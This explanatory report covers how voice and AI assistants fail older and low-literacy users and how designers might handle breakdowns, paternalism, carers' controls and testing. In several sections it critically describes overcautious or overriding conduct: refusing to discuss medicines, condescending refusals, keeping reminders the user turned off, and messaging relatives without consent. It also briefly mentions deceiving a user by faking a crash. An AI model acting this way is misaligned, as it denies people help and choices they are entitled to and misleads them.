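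In the same group's broader home trials, care partners tended to give the commands themselves instead of continuing to teach the person with memory problems the right words. That gets the task done, but the person then depends on someone else being there. The title of a related paper by Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2025), *It feels like hard work trying to talk to it*, describes the experience well.

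Training may prevent some breakdowns. Upadhyay, Heung and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Exploration & Long-Term Use of Voice Assistants by Older Adults*, interviewed ten residents of a care community who had used Alexa for at least a year. Staff had demonstrated the device and handed out weekly flyers listing commands to try, and residents said these helped them discover what it could do. But the study didn't count errors and included only people who had kept using Alexa. Printed flyers are also of little use to people who can't read them.

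There is hardly any evidence about how people with low literacy repair breakdowns in spoken exchanges with an assistant. In *Designing Voice-First Ambient Interfaces to Support Aging in Place*, Cuadra, Bethune and colleagues studied five people, including a man with low literacy. The participants used an Echo Show, a speaker with a screen, for about two months, but they could phone or text the researchers for support, so we can't tell how he would have coped alone.

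Cuadra and colleagues also describe work by Harrington and colleagues with Black older adults from poorer backgrounds. Many had trouble starting an exchange or wording a question so that they got a relevant answer. They compared talking to the assistant to code-switching, or changing how they speak in different settings. Asking them to "try saying that differently" can therefore be unwelcome as well as unhelpful.

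### Mishearing older voices

A man in the Johns Hopkins study asked about Joe Biden's family. Alexa heard "virus family" and described the Mayaro virus.

Researchers usually measure speech recognition errors by the word error rate, which is the number of words a recogniser gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number the person said. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) reports this rate for 83 older Americans who read Alexa commands aloud. The average was about 12% for people with normal cognition, 14% for those with mild cognitive impairment and 32% for those with dementia. The first two figures were not significantly different. A rate of 32% means about two errors in a six-word command such as "Alexa, turn the bedroom light on".

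Cohn and colleagues used two versions of the speech recogniser Whisper that are small enough to run on a laptop. The larger one made fewer errors, especially for people with dementia, so a stronger recogniser would probably narrow the gap further. But the participants were reading aloud, and recognisers generally make more errors on ordinary speech.

Tests suggest that speech recognition models make more errors on older adults' conversation than on speech read aloud. In *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025), the largest Whisper model had a word error rate of 12% when older Dutch adults talked to a chatbot, and another model, Voxtral, had 17%. On recordings of Dutch adults reading aloud, the rates were 4% and 5%. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) reports a rate of 8.6% for the largest Whisper model on older adults' spontaneous speech.

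In that last test, the Whisper models tended to leave out hesitations. Dropping "um" from "Send it to, um, Maria" raises the error rate without harming the request, though it removes a sign that the speaker was unsure. Even when the error rate is very low, a request can fail if the one wrong word is "Maria".

Adjusting the recogniser to a person's voice during use has so far brought small gains. The method in *Decoding while Adapting* (2026) reduced the word error rate on older English speakers by 0.61 percentage points, or about one word in 160. Cohn and colleagues suggest having people read a few phrases aloud during setup so the assistant can learn their voice. Someone who can't read them could repeat them after the assistant.

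Cohn and colleagues also suggest letting the user or a carer listen to doubtful recordings later and correct the transcripts. This would spare people with dementia a long repair in the middle of a task, but it wouldn't help with the request that had just failed. A carer would hear things the person might not want to share, so Cohn and colleagues would let the person decide who can listen.

### When a pause ends the request

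Many assistants, like FormBharo, treat a short silence as a sign that the person has finished speaking. Four of Pradhan and colleagues' seven participants had trouble with the Echo Dot timing out before they finished a command. One woman said she had to start over and then hurried because she worried it would shut off again.

The Johns Hopkins researchers had turned on an Alexa setting that gives people more time to finish speaking. Alexa still captured only part of 29 requests, and the researchers attributed another 23 incomplete requests to the user. Some of those 23 may have come from people who were still thinking.

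Cohn and colleagues recommend that assistants wait longer for people with dementia, who spoke more slowly than other participants. But pauses took up a smaller share of their recordings, and the researchers suggest that this group may have paused less between "Alexa" and the command. The results are better evidence for slow speech than for long pauses, at least when people are reading.

A longer wait, however, delays every answer and gives the microphone more time to pick up the television. The assistant could use the words as well as the silence to judge whether the person has finished. "Remind me to" is obviously unfinished, so the assistant should keep listening, while "What time is it?" needs no extra wait. If the person carries on after a pause, the assistant should join the two parts instead of treating the second as a new request.

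A button that starts and stops the recording avoids the guesswork for anyone who can press it. It also removes the need for a wake word (the name that makes a device start listening). Four of the seven infrequent technology users said "Alexis" during setup, and two still did in the third week. Cohn and colleagues had to exclude two people with dementia who had trouble saying the wake word correctly.

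### Work out what kind of failure it is

Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, studied what people said when a smartwatch assistant failed to understand them. The watch is for older and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries, and most of the 500 or more users in the study were aged 60 to 90. About 6 to 7% of requests fell below the confidence level the software needed to act. The researchers removed duplicates and sorted the remaining 3,030 requests by hand.

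In 71% of them, the watch had picked up background speech, such as a conversation or the television. Of the 892 utterances meant for the watch, 731 (82%) were clear requests for something it could do, 103 (12%) were clear requests for something it couldn't do, and only 58 (7%) were unclear.

"Please rephrase that" would therefore have been the wrong response most of the time. The figures depend on the researchers' judgement of transcripts, since they couldn't ask the wearers what they had meant. The figures also cover only failures that the watch detected, so they exclude exchanges where it did the wrong thing without detecting a problem, as Alexa did when it misread people's intent.

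Schneider and colleagues propose a different response for each cause. This table extends their idea to the other failures described here:

| What went wrong | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Nobody was speaking to it | Stay silent |
| It misheard a word | Repeat what it heard and check the doubtful word |
| It stopped listening too soon | Keep the first part and let the person finish |
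| It misread a clear request | Say how it took the request and offer the next most likely meaning |
| It can't do the task | Say so, and suggest another way to get it done |
| The request has several likely meanings | Ask a clarifying question |

Software can do some of this sorting quickly. The best small classifier was 91% accurate at telling speech meant for the watch from everything else, and did better than three small language models. A second classifier then chose the right function or response for 84% of the real requests. The researchers didn't test whether this sorting helped wearers get what they wanted.

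Under the expected-cost rule, the watch should risk asking an unneeded question rather than running the wrong function. Ignoring a real request can be even worse, because the watch can make emergency calls and the first classifier dismissed about one in ten real requests as background speech. If the doubtful words include "help" or "emergency", the watch should check with the wearer even if the words more likely came from the television.

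### A repair in five steps

Suppose the owner says "Send Maria the picture from Sunday", and the assistant sends it to Maria at the pharmacy. A repair could go like this:

1. The assistant notices the objection. The owner may say "No", interrupt or repeat the request. The assistant stops talking and pauses anything it is still doing.
2. It undoes the action if it can. Withdrawing the picture is more urgent than explaining the mistake. If the app doesn't allow that, the assistant should say so plainly, because the owner may want to ring the pharmacy.
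3. It says what it understood, as in "I sent it to Maria at the pharmacy." The owner can then tell which part was wrong.
4. It offers one alternative, such as "Did you mean your sister Maria?" It keeps the picture, which nobody has objected to, and doesn't suggest the pharmacy again.
5. If that fails too, it hands over to a person the owner has chosen. With the owner's agreement, it passes on what they wanted and what has already gone wrong, so that they don't have to start again.

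None of these studies tested the five steps together, but there is some evidence for individual steps. For the third step, *Navigating Errors* (Pulido, 2026) tested types of error message on 40 older and younger adults. When a voice assistant had failed to carry out a task, a fuller explanation was associated with lower mental effort, as measured by behaviour, than the other messages in both age groups. Fuller messages didn't clearly help with other kinds of error, so an assistant shouldn't explain every failure at length.

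The timing of the fifth step is based on the Johns Hopkins figures and on people's habit of giving up after two or three repeats, which means many are about to stop by the second failed repair. The assistant should hand over to a person sooner if the matter is urgent or if it already knows it can't do the task. Questions about a missed dose should go to a pharmacist or nurse rather than to whichever relative answers first.

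Failures are hard to notice because users often don't react to them. People in the Johns Hopkins homes reacted aloud to only 14% of the 632 errors. They said "no" after 27 and interrupted Alexa after 21. Some reactions were misleading, since people laughed 14 times and thanked Alexa six times.

Attempts to fix the problem are a much better sign that someone has noticed it. When Mahmood and colleagues counted these as well, they could tell that people had noticed about 80% of the breakdowns. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) similarly treats repeated or reworded prompts in written conversations with AI as a sign of difficulty. The other 20% of breakdowns are a reason for the assistant to say what it has done after any action that matters, since the person may not realise that anything is wrong.

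A user may also repeat a request that worked the first time. In the three-week study, 15% of the commands repeated or slightly rephrased the one before. Pradhan and colleagues couldn't tell from the logs whether the first attempt had failed or the person wanted the same information again, such as the time.

### Corrections nobody needed

An assistant that reacts to every possible objection will sometimes apologise when it was right. Mahmood and colleagues cite earlier research in which people thought better of a voice assistant that corrected its own mistakes, but worse of one that corrected itself too much.

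The share of corrections that are needless depends on how often the assistant fails. Suppose, for illustration, that it catches 80% of its mistakes and wrongly flags 10% of successful exchanges. If 25 exchanges in 100 go wrong, it will offer 20 useful corrections and about 8 needless ones. If only 5 in 100 go wrong, it will offer 4 useful corrections and 9 or 10 needless ones. As the assistant improves, its developers should require stronger evidence before it offers a correction.

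The response should also match the strength of the evidence that the assistant made a mistake. A plain "No, not her" justifies undoing the action immediately. If someone only repeats "Remind me about my tablets at six", deleting the first reminder would be risky, since they may want to be sure that it exists. Replying "You have a reminder for your tablets at six" would reassure them if the reminder was what they wanted, and let them correct it if it wasn't.

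### What language models have changed so far

Halfway through their study, Mahmood and colleagues added a version of Alexa that passed questions to GPT-3.5, a long-outdated OpenAI model. People in only four of the 15 homes tried it, partly because they had to open it separately each time. It failed in 20 of 64 exchanges (31%), while ordinary Alexa failed on 43% of information questions. This is only weak evidence that the GPT-3.5 version was better, because few people used it and the two versions were asked different questions.

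Most of the failures came from the software around the model, which misheard people or had trouble starting and ending the conversation. One woman tried to finish by saying "Okay, thank you" and "nothing else", but the assistant carried on until she said "Alexa, stop." A better language model wouldn't have fixed this unless the developers had also let it decide when the conversation was over. But when Alexa cut off the end of a question about why a bedroom should be dark, the model still answered it.

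Field evidence on newer assistants is still limited. Zubatiy and colleagues have begun a trial of Robin, a language-model assistant that runs on Echo Dots, in the apartments of older people who live independently in an assisted living community. Some conversations last more than five minutes and dozens of turns, whereas the group's earlier devices typically handled one command at a time. The group hasn't yet published error or recovery rates.

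Some failures in the early reports would be hard to detect from a "no" or a repeated request. A former English teacher said Robin discussed her book like "a student who used SparkNotes", a brand of study guide. The conversation hadn't broken down, and rewording her question might only have produced another shallow answer.

Robin also starts a conversation twice a day, at times the person chooses. If nobody replies, the logs can't show whether the person heard everything they needed or was out of the room. This hardly matters for a weather forecast, but if a medicine reminder gets no reply, the assistant should try again later. If there is still no reply, it should let somebody know, provided the person agreed beforehand.

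## Help without overriding the person's choices

Telling a daughter that her mother hasn't answered a medicine reminder is helpful if the mother agreed beforehand. Without her agreement, it is paternalism, even when the worry behind it is reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions for paternalism: someone interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, does so without that person's consent, and does so only because they believe the person will be better off.

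The second condition covers people who never find out about the interference. The mother can't object to a message she doesn't know about, but she hasn't consented to it either. Withholding information that someone has a right to is also interference, so an assistant can be paternalistic just by leaving things out. The third condition excludes some behaviour that feels the same to the user, such as an assistant refusing to discuss doses because its developer fears a lawsuit. That refusal is meant to protect the developer rather than the user.

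### Soft and hard paternalism

John Stuart Mill imagined a person about to walk onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him in a language he understands, a soft paternalist would hold him back, but only to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist holds that he must be free to go, while a hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway.

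An assistant can usually warn the person, so soft paternalism seldom gives it a reason to hold anyone back for long. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, defines the soft view a little differently, saying that interference can be justified only when the person's choice to act wasn't substantially voluntary. The difference matters for someone with advanced dementia, who may not understand the danger however well a carer explains it. Under Arneson's definition, the carer could be justified in continuing to stop him.

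Philosophers also distinguish mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. Suppose a woman wants to free up space on her phone and is about to delete photos that take up very little space. Deleting them is a poor means to her own end, and the assistant should tell her so. If she wants the photos gone because they make her sad, she isn't making a mistake. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, makes a related distinction between judging a person mistaken by a standard within her own outlook, which includes her ideal self, and judging her by a standard wholly outside it. An assistant can at least check the first kind of judgement by asking her.

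The best argument for hard paternalism is that some choices destroy later ones. On roughly these grounds, Mill opposed letting people sell themselves into slavery, and a pensioner who transfers her life savings also loses a lot of future freedom. But an assistant is badly placed to judge whether to override her choice. It may have only a few messages from her, and it may have transcribed one of them wrongly. The same model also serves millions of people, so a bad rule would override many informed choices.

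### How interpretation can override a choice

Each of these behaviours has a version that checks the person's choice and a version that overrides it:

| What the assistant does | Checks the choice | Overrides the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the goal | "Do you want the reminders off for good, or just today?" | Turns the reminders down and leaves them on |
| Simplifies | Gives a short answer and offers the rest | Leaves out a side effect so as not to worry her |
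| Confirms | Checks once before something she can't undo | Keeps asking until she gives up |
| Involves a relative | "Would you like to ring your daughter about this?" | Messages the daughter without asking |

Changing the goal is the easiest of these to miss, because interpretation always means replacing a person's words with what they probably meant. Someone who says "Stop reminding me about my tablets" might well want only today's alarm silenced. A developer can therefore defend keeping tomorrow's alarm as an interpretation of the request, even when the only evidence for it is that it's safer. Under the expected-cost rule, a serious possible harm is a good reason to ask what the person meant, but it doesn't make it more likely that they meant something other than what they said.

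Repeatedly asking a user to confirm a request can undermine her choice, even though each question leaves the decision with her. If she has to listen to five questions, she may drop a request she had every right to make. Too many questions also make the important ones less effective. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, warns that asking for approval of trivial actions could get users into the habit of approving everything.

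Nudges are another borderline case. A nudge, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the term, changes how options appear without forbidding any of them or changing the incentives much. An assistant that offers "archive" before "delete" is nudging, and most people can still choose "delete". But someone who can't read the second button, or who stops listening before the assistant reaches it, effectively has only one option.

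### What older people want from an assistant

In the review by An and colleagues, 11 of the 15 studies that reported older people's acceptance of conversational agents for health found it was low. One reason was stigma, as people saw an agent as something for "someone who needs help" and didn't want that label. Some feared that it would take over their thinking and decisions, or that they would become inactive if it did things like fetch their slippers. In one study, people with dementia thought an agent might make them more confident but also felt it constantly reminded them that they were getting old.

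*Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) separates four parts of autonomy: making informed decisions, pursuing one's own goals, controlling the agent, and fitting it responsibly into life with other people. An assistant can support one of these without supporting the others. For example, it might help a woman reach her goal of walking more but give her no way to turn off its exercise reminders.

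That example is close to what people in earlier studies said. Many preferred an agent that waited for them to start. Some liked exercise reminders but insisted on being able to turn them off completely. They also wanted to approve health information before a doctor saw it, and one person hoped the agent would describe them as "a happy person".

People can want control and still want help. In a Wizard-of-Oz study that An cites, low-income older adults expected an assistant to recommend medicines or advise them whether to see a doctor, as long as it made clear that the advice came from validated sources. Medical consultations were expensive for them. People who live alone have also said they want help in emergencies such as falls.

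An draws on relational autonomy, an idea from feminist philosophy, in which a person can exercise autonomy by giving a task to someone who will carry out her decision. If she says "You pick the photo", that is also a choice, and an assistant that keeps handing the decision back to her isn't respecting it.

None of this gives designers a precise target. An's position paper proposes adapting psychological scales to measure how much autonomy older people feel they have with an agent, for example whether they can direct the conversation. Until someone does that, claims that a product "preserves autonomy" are hard to test.

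### Patronising speech

Elderspeak is a way of talking to older people as if they were small children, with a high pitch, slow speech, very short sentences and names like "dear". In 1999, the psychologists Susan Kemper and Tamara Harden tested features of elderspeak separately with older adults who had to follow spoken instructions. Adding explanation and using fewer nested clauses improved people's performance. Shorter sentences, slower speech and higher pitch didn't, and people reported more trouble communicating when the speaker used them.

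Elderspeak may also provoke resistance. In 2009, Kristine Williams and colleagues analysed recordings of nursing home staff caring for 20 residents with dementia. The estimated probability that a resident would resist care was 55% when staff used elderspeak and 26% when they talked normally. Staff may have been more likely to use elderspeak with someone who was already upset, so the way they spoke may not explain the whole difference.

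These studies are about people rather than software, but the first gives a developer something specific to do. A voice assistant should explain more and nest fewer clauses for everyone, and slow down when the listener asks. It shouldn't slow down because an account lists a birth year of 1944. (Someone with hearing loss may still want slower speech, which is a good reason to make it easy to request.)

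An assistant can avoid elderspeak and still sound warm. "The stove is still on, so I wanted to let you know" is warm, but "Did we forget the stove again, dear?" would probably annoy the person hearing it. Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, showed 140 older adults storyboards in which an assistant gave a man a routine reminder or an emergency alert and explained why. Participants rated the explanations more favourably when the assistant was highly agreeable. In emergencies, they responded especially well when it cited what was happening in the home at that moment instead of something the man had said before. However, participants were judging advice given to someone else, and people may be less tolerant of advice given to them.

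Less evidence exists on how language models treat people who give their age. The closest experiments varied education or health literacy instead, and found some condescending refusals and slightly less detailed health answers. Age might have a similar effect, but those results can't show it, since many older people are highly educated.

A developer could test whether an assistant answers older users differently by sending the same requests with and without "I'm 82" and comparing the content as well as the tone. Some differences would be appropriate. An 82-year-old who asks about sleeping pills should hear about the risk of falls, which matters much less at 30. A question about cropping a photo should get the same answer at any age.

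### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026 and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The update also added guidance on memory and personalisation, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The 2025 version has detailed rules on interpretation, but OpenAI has since revised some of them, including those on side effects.

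In that version, OpenAI told its models to consider the intent behind a request as well as its wording, but never to pursue goals that the instructions don't state or logically require. If a user has trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest what to say but must not message the colleague itself. The same rule would stop it from messaging a user's daughter. The model may push back politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests, while respecting the user's final decision.

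OpenAI added two principles for models that take actions in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The model must stay within a scope the user has agreed to, and must prefer actions that are easy to reverse. It can't exceed that scope even when doing so seems to be in the user's best interest, which comes close to a ban on hard paternalism through action. OpenAI gives a broader reason in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which is that it would be judging morality on a very large scale if its models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society.

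Under one of the 2025 rules, the model should generally assume that a person has the goals and preferences of an average, reasonable human being, so that it doesn't ask trivial questions. This rule suits older and low-literacy users less well. A written reply works for the average person but not for the courier who can't read, whose preferences are reasonable but uncommon among the people developers tend to have in mind.

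Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has similar aims but leaves more to the model's judgement. Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and care about their long-term wellbeing. When someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy.

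OpenAI's scope rule is easier to check because an auditor can compare what the model did with what the user approved. Anthropic's approach should work better for requests nobody planned for, but two runs of the same model could strike the balance differently. Neither document is evidence of how a model behaves, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its production models didn't yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

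### A transfer after a phone call

Suppose a woman says, "Send £9,000 to this account. The man from the bank is on the phone and says my money isn't safe." This fits a common fraud in which a caller pretends to work for the bank and persuades the victim to transfer money to the fraudster's account.

If a caller posing as her bank has persuaded a user to move her money to keep it safe, the assistant should give her the fact she lacks and a way to check it: "Banks don't ask people to move money to keep it safe. Please hang up and ring the number on the back of your card. I'll keep the payment ready." This is soft paternalism at most, because it delays the payment by a few minutes and leaves her free to send it. Asking "Are you sure?" won't reveal the mistake, because she is sure. Asking why she wants to send the money is more intrusive and may not work either, since callers often tell victims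 what to answer.

If the bank confirms that nobody there called the user, she will probably cancel the payment herself. If the payment turns out to be for a builder she hired, the assistant should send it without further argument.

The hard case is the woman who won't check. An assistant could reasonably decline to send a payment that looks so much like fraud, because she is acting on false information and the money may be impossible to recover. It should tell her that it is declining and why. Pretending that the app has crashed would deceive her, and she might go on trusting the caller.

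If the assistant refuses to make a payment, most people can pay another way, but someone who can't use the banking app without the assistant may be unable to pay at all. The assistant should therefore connect them to the bank's staff, who can ask more questions and see more of their account.

Rules for US brokerage firms already separate these roles. Firms must make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact from individual customers of every age. They may also temporarily hold a withdrawal if they reasonably believe that someone is exploiting a customer aged 65 or over, or a younger adult whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. An assistant could copy two features of these rules: age alone isn't enough for a hold, and the customer chooses the contact in advance.

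### A missed pill

A man asks, "I missed my pill this morning. Can I take two tonight?" Answering him truthfully doesn't interfere with his choice, because he asked for the information. Refusing to discuss medicines would interfere with it, since he may take two anyway without the information he asked for.

The usual advice is not to take a double dose to make up for a forgotten one, but the right advice depends on the medicine, so an assistant that gives everyone the same warning will sometimes be wrong. With some contraceptive pills, for example, a person who has missed one should take it when she remembers, even if that means taking two in a day.

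The least intrusive useful step is to say, "Don't take an extra one yet. Which medicine is it?" He can read out the name or, if he finds that hard, show the box to the camera. The assistant should then ask whether he's certain he missed it. In the medicine reminder trial, people with mild cognitive impairment sometimes asked whether they had already taken their medicine, and he may have the same doubt. Checking a pill organiser, if he uses one, might settle the question.

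Once the assistant knows the medicine's name, it can give him the instructions, or help him ring a pharmacist if they're unclear. It doesn't need to tell his family. If he has already taken too much, then before any questions about boxes he needs urgent advice from a poison line or a doctor, and an ambulance if he feels seriously unwell.

### Delete all my photos

"Delete all my photos" is a clear request, but the person may not know how much it covers. On an iPhone that uses iCloud Photos, deleting a picture from the phone also deletes it from the owner's other devices. Someone who only wanted to clear space could lose the family album on their tablet.

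Before deleting someone's photos, an assistant can help them notice a mistake by saying, "That's 4,212 photos, and they'll go from your tablet too. Shall I delete them?" Stating how many photos will go, and from where, is more informative than a general warning, and the person doesn't have to explain their reasons. If they say yes, the assistant should delete the photos and mention that the person has 30 days to recover them.

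In a similar example from the 2025 Model Spec, a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails. The model proposes archiving them instead, so that the user can recover them, and asks whether that's acceptable. Asking is essential because if the model archived the emails without telling the user, the user would think they were gone. With photos, that could do real harm, because a person may be deleting them so that someone else who uses the phone can't find them.

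Deleted pictures still take up storage during the 30 days before the phone removes them permanently. If the person wanted to free up space, the assistant should explain this and offer to empty the folder. It should ask for separate confirmation first, because emptying the folder can't be undone.

### Adapting to a guess about age or literacy

All three cases work the same way for a 30-year-old, which is some evidence that an assistant doesn't need to guess anyone's age to protect them. The argument for guessing is mainly that it saves users the effort of explaining what they need. Someone who can't read the settings menu can't use it to ask for spoken replies, and many people are embarrassed to say they have trouble reading.

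Developers already adapt AI assistants for younger users. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. The principles include encouraging teenagers to involve parents or guardians. This argument doesn't apply to people of 75, who are adults with full legal rights and differ from one another too much for one set of rules to suit them all.

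Guesses based on age are also often wrong, as the brisk older speakers in the Edinburgh appointment experiment showed. A wrong guess can insult people, especially those who already worry that using an assistant makes them look old or needy. If an assistant leaves out information because of its guess, the person can't correct the mistake because they don't know what's missing.

An assistant has better grounds for adapting to what someone says and does than to their age. If a man sends only voice notes, the assistant can reply by voice. If he asks it to repeat two answers, it can make the third one shorter. These are still guesses, since he may be sending voice notes because he is driving, or asking for repeats because there is a lorry outside. But unlike his birth date, which never changes, his next message can show that the assistant guessed wrong.

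An and colleagues suggest adapting to stages of ageing, which range from managing daily activities with little help to needing extensive care. The assistant would take on more of each task as a person's needs grew. These stages are a better guide than age because they describe what people can do. But moving someone into the last stage after a few confused conversations would be a serious judgement, and an infection might have caused the confusion. A change that large should involve the person and those who know her.

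Offering a setting to everybody avoids singling anyone out. The assistant might say to each new user, "I can read my answers aloud. Just say 'read it'." People who don't need the setting lose a few seconds. If the assistant makes the offer only once, during setup, a son setting up the phone for his parent may be the only one who hears it, so the assistant should repeat the offer when it's likely to be useful.

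It seems best for an assistant to base offers of help on what a person does, such as "Would you like me to read this out?", and let them accept or decline. It may also make small changes without asking if they're obvious and easy to reverse, like replying by voice to a voice note. It should never use a guess about age or literacy to decide which facts someone hears or which choices they get.

### When a relative or carer sets up the device

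A helper who sets up an assistant for someone can keep influencing what it does long afterward. If a son writes in his mother's settings, "Keep answers simple and don't let her buy anything," the model would probably treat his rule as her own wish. This is because the 2025 Model Spec bases an instruction's authority on whether it comes from OpenAI, a developer or a user, with no separate level for a carer.

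If a son turns off shopping on his mother's assistant, she might agree with the rule or might never have heard of it. The assistant could help by recording who made each setting and telling her when one affects a request: "Your son turned off shopping. Do you want to change that?" Her son could still choose the text size and add phone numbers, but he should need her agreement to read her conversations or block things she asks for.

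Families don't always agree about these devices. An and colleagues cite one study in which some relatives saw an assistant as a tool for independence while others found it cumbersome, and another in which an older person's use of an Amazon Echo disturbed the rest of the household. They found no studies that explicitly addressed how older people fit agents responsibly into shared life, so advice about carers' controls rests more on principle than on evidence.

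The most developed principle comes from disability law. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires countries to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and to give them access to the support they need to use it. This is the basis for supported decision-making, in which a helper explains the options and the person decides, unlike substitute decision-making, in which a guardian decides for them.

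In 2014, the UN committee that oversees the convention concluded that when a person's wishes remain unclear after significant efforts to find out, others should follow the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences rather than an outsider's view of their best interests. An assistant's task is very similar. If a woman with dementia can't say which photo she wants to send her sister, the assistant should look at what she has usually sent her and ignore which photo her son thinks is most suitable.

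Article 12 also requires safeguards to ensure that measures are free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, fit the person's circumstances, last as short a time as possible and undergo regular independent review. A son's permanent, unexplained block on shopping would meet few of these requirements, especially if he expects to inherit the money.

The convention binds countries, not AI assistants, and the United States hasn't ratified it. When Canada and Australia joined, they declared that they understood it to allow substitute decision-making in some circumstances. Someone may therefore have lawful authority over a parent's bank account. An assistant shouldn't accept that someone has this authority just because he says "I'm her son", and authority over the account doesn't include deciding who the parent can call.

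A company could also use signs that someone is vulnerable to take advantage of them. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An assistant that noticed a user was confused and pressed them to buy expensive subscriptions could fall under the ban.

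A patronising tone or a needlessly simple answer wouldn't meet the act's high threshold. The act also doesn't name low literacy. A person who reads with difficulty might qualify through a disability or their social situation, but a company could dispute that, and the person would first have to realise that the assistant had treated them differently.

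## Test the assistant with the people it is meant for

Users who don't realise that an assistant has misunderstood or patronised them won't complain, so its developer has to look for these failures before release. This requires a test in which older people and people who read with difficulty make their own requests.

### A procedure in six steps

1. Recruit people who differ in age, reading and device experience, and measure all three. A short reading test is better than asking about schooling, and watching someone open a photo is better than asking them to rate their skills. The group should include a good reader of 75 with a first smartphone and a poor reader of 35 who uses one all day. Otherwise the results can't separate age from inexperience.
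2. Collect requests before anyone sees a sample wording, as Zhan and colleagues did. "What would you like your phone to do?" leaves the phrasing to the person, while "Ask it to send a photo" supplies half of it.
3. Write down what the person meant before the assistant responds, because a plausible result can change what they remember wanting. For "Send Maria the picture from Sunday", the record should include which Maria, which picture, that any app will do, and that the picture must stay out of the family chat.
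4. Run the assistant with the person there to answer its questions. The researcher doesn't help, and makes sure that messages and payments go to dummy accounts.
5. Score the result twice. First ask the person whether the assistant did what they wanted, then compare what it did with the written record.
6. Report each group's results separately as well as the average.

The fifth step needs both checks because they often disagree. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks. Software scored the customer-service agent by comparing the final database with the expected one. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the software marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. When only the software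 marked a failure, some participants may have missed a real mistake, but others may have got an acceptable result that didn't match the expected database.

The case for the sixth step comes from *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026). A shopping agent succeeded in 45.2% of tasks with the study's US participants. With people aged 55 and over, it succeeded in 52.1% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that reporting by age alone would have missed.

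### What to count

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Right outcome | The person gets what they meant, with no wrong action on the way |
| Wrong action | The assistant sends, changes or deletes something against the person's wishes, even if someone repairs it later |
| Unnoticed failure | The person believes the task went well when it didn't |
| Questions per task | All the questions the assistant asks, divided by the number of tasks |
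| Unanswerable questions | Questions that the person can't answer, or answers in a way that contradicts the written record |
| Abandonment | The person gives up or turns to someone else |
| Needless private items | Messages, photos or other personal data that the assistant opens although the task doesn't require them |

The last measure needs a log of everything the assistant opens, whereas AgentCIBench counted only what agents disclosed.

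An improvement in one measure can make another worse. Suppose a developer tries three versions of an assistant on 100 tasks each, with these invented results:

| Per 100 tasks | Guesses | Asks more | Searches more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outcome | 70 | 80 | 84 |
| Wrong action | 26 | 7 | 13 |
| Abandonment | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Unnoticed failure | 12 | 3 | 8 |
| Questions asked | 20 | 130 | 30 |
| Unanswerable questions | 5 | 39 | 6 |
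| Needless private items | 10 | 10 | 240 |

The version that searches more gets the most outcomes right, but it opens 240 items it didn't need. The version that asks more questions takes the fewest wrong actions, but the most people abandon it. Counting only wrong actions would be misleading, because an assistant that refused every request would take none.

Suppose half the tasks came from confident readers and half from people who read with difficulty. The version that guesses got 37 of 50 right for the confident readers and 33 of 50 for the others. The version that asks more questions got 46 and 34. Nine of the ten additional correct tasks came from confident readers, while people who read with difficulty abandoned 12 of the 13 tasks that were left unfinished with this version. The developer should probably keep the questions but make them easier to answer, then test again.

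### What 100 tasks can establish

If 100 people each bring one request and the assistant gets 80 right, its true success rate could still be well above or below 80%. The standard error, which measures how much the result would vary between tests, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, using the formula *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for right-or-wrong scores. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 88%. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 such tests. The Wilson formula, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 71% to 87%.

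The interval is wider for each half of the group. It runs from 54% to 79% for the half with 34 right out of 50, and from 81% to 97% for the half with 46 right. These intervals don't overlap, so the gap between the two halves is unlikely to be chance. Detecting a gap of five points would take a much larger test.

All this assumes that the tasks are independent. But if ten people bring ten requests each, each person's requests share a voice, vocabulary and phone. In the extreme case, the assistant always understands eight people and never understands the other two. It still gets 80 of 100 requests right, but the developer has learned only that it worked for eight people out of ten, and the interval for that is 49% to 94%.

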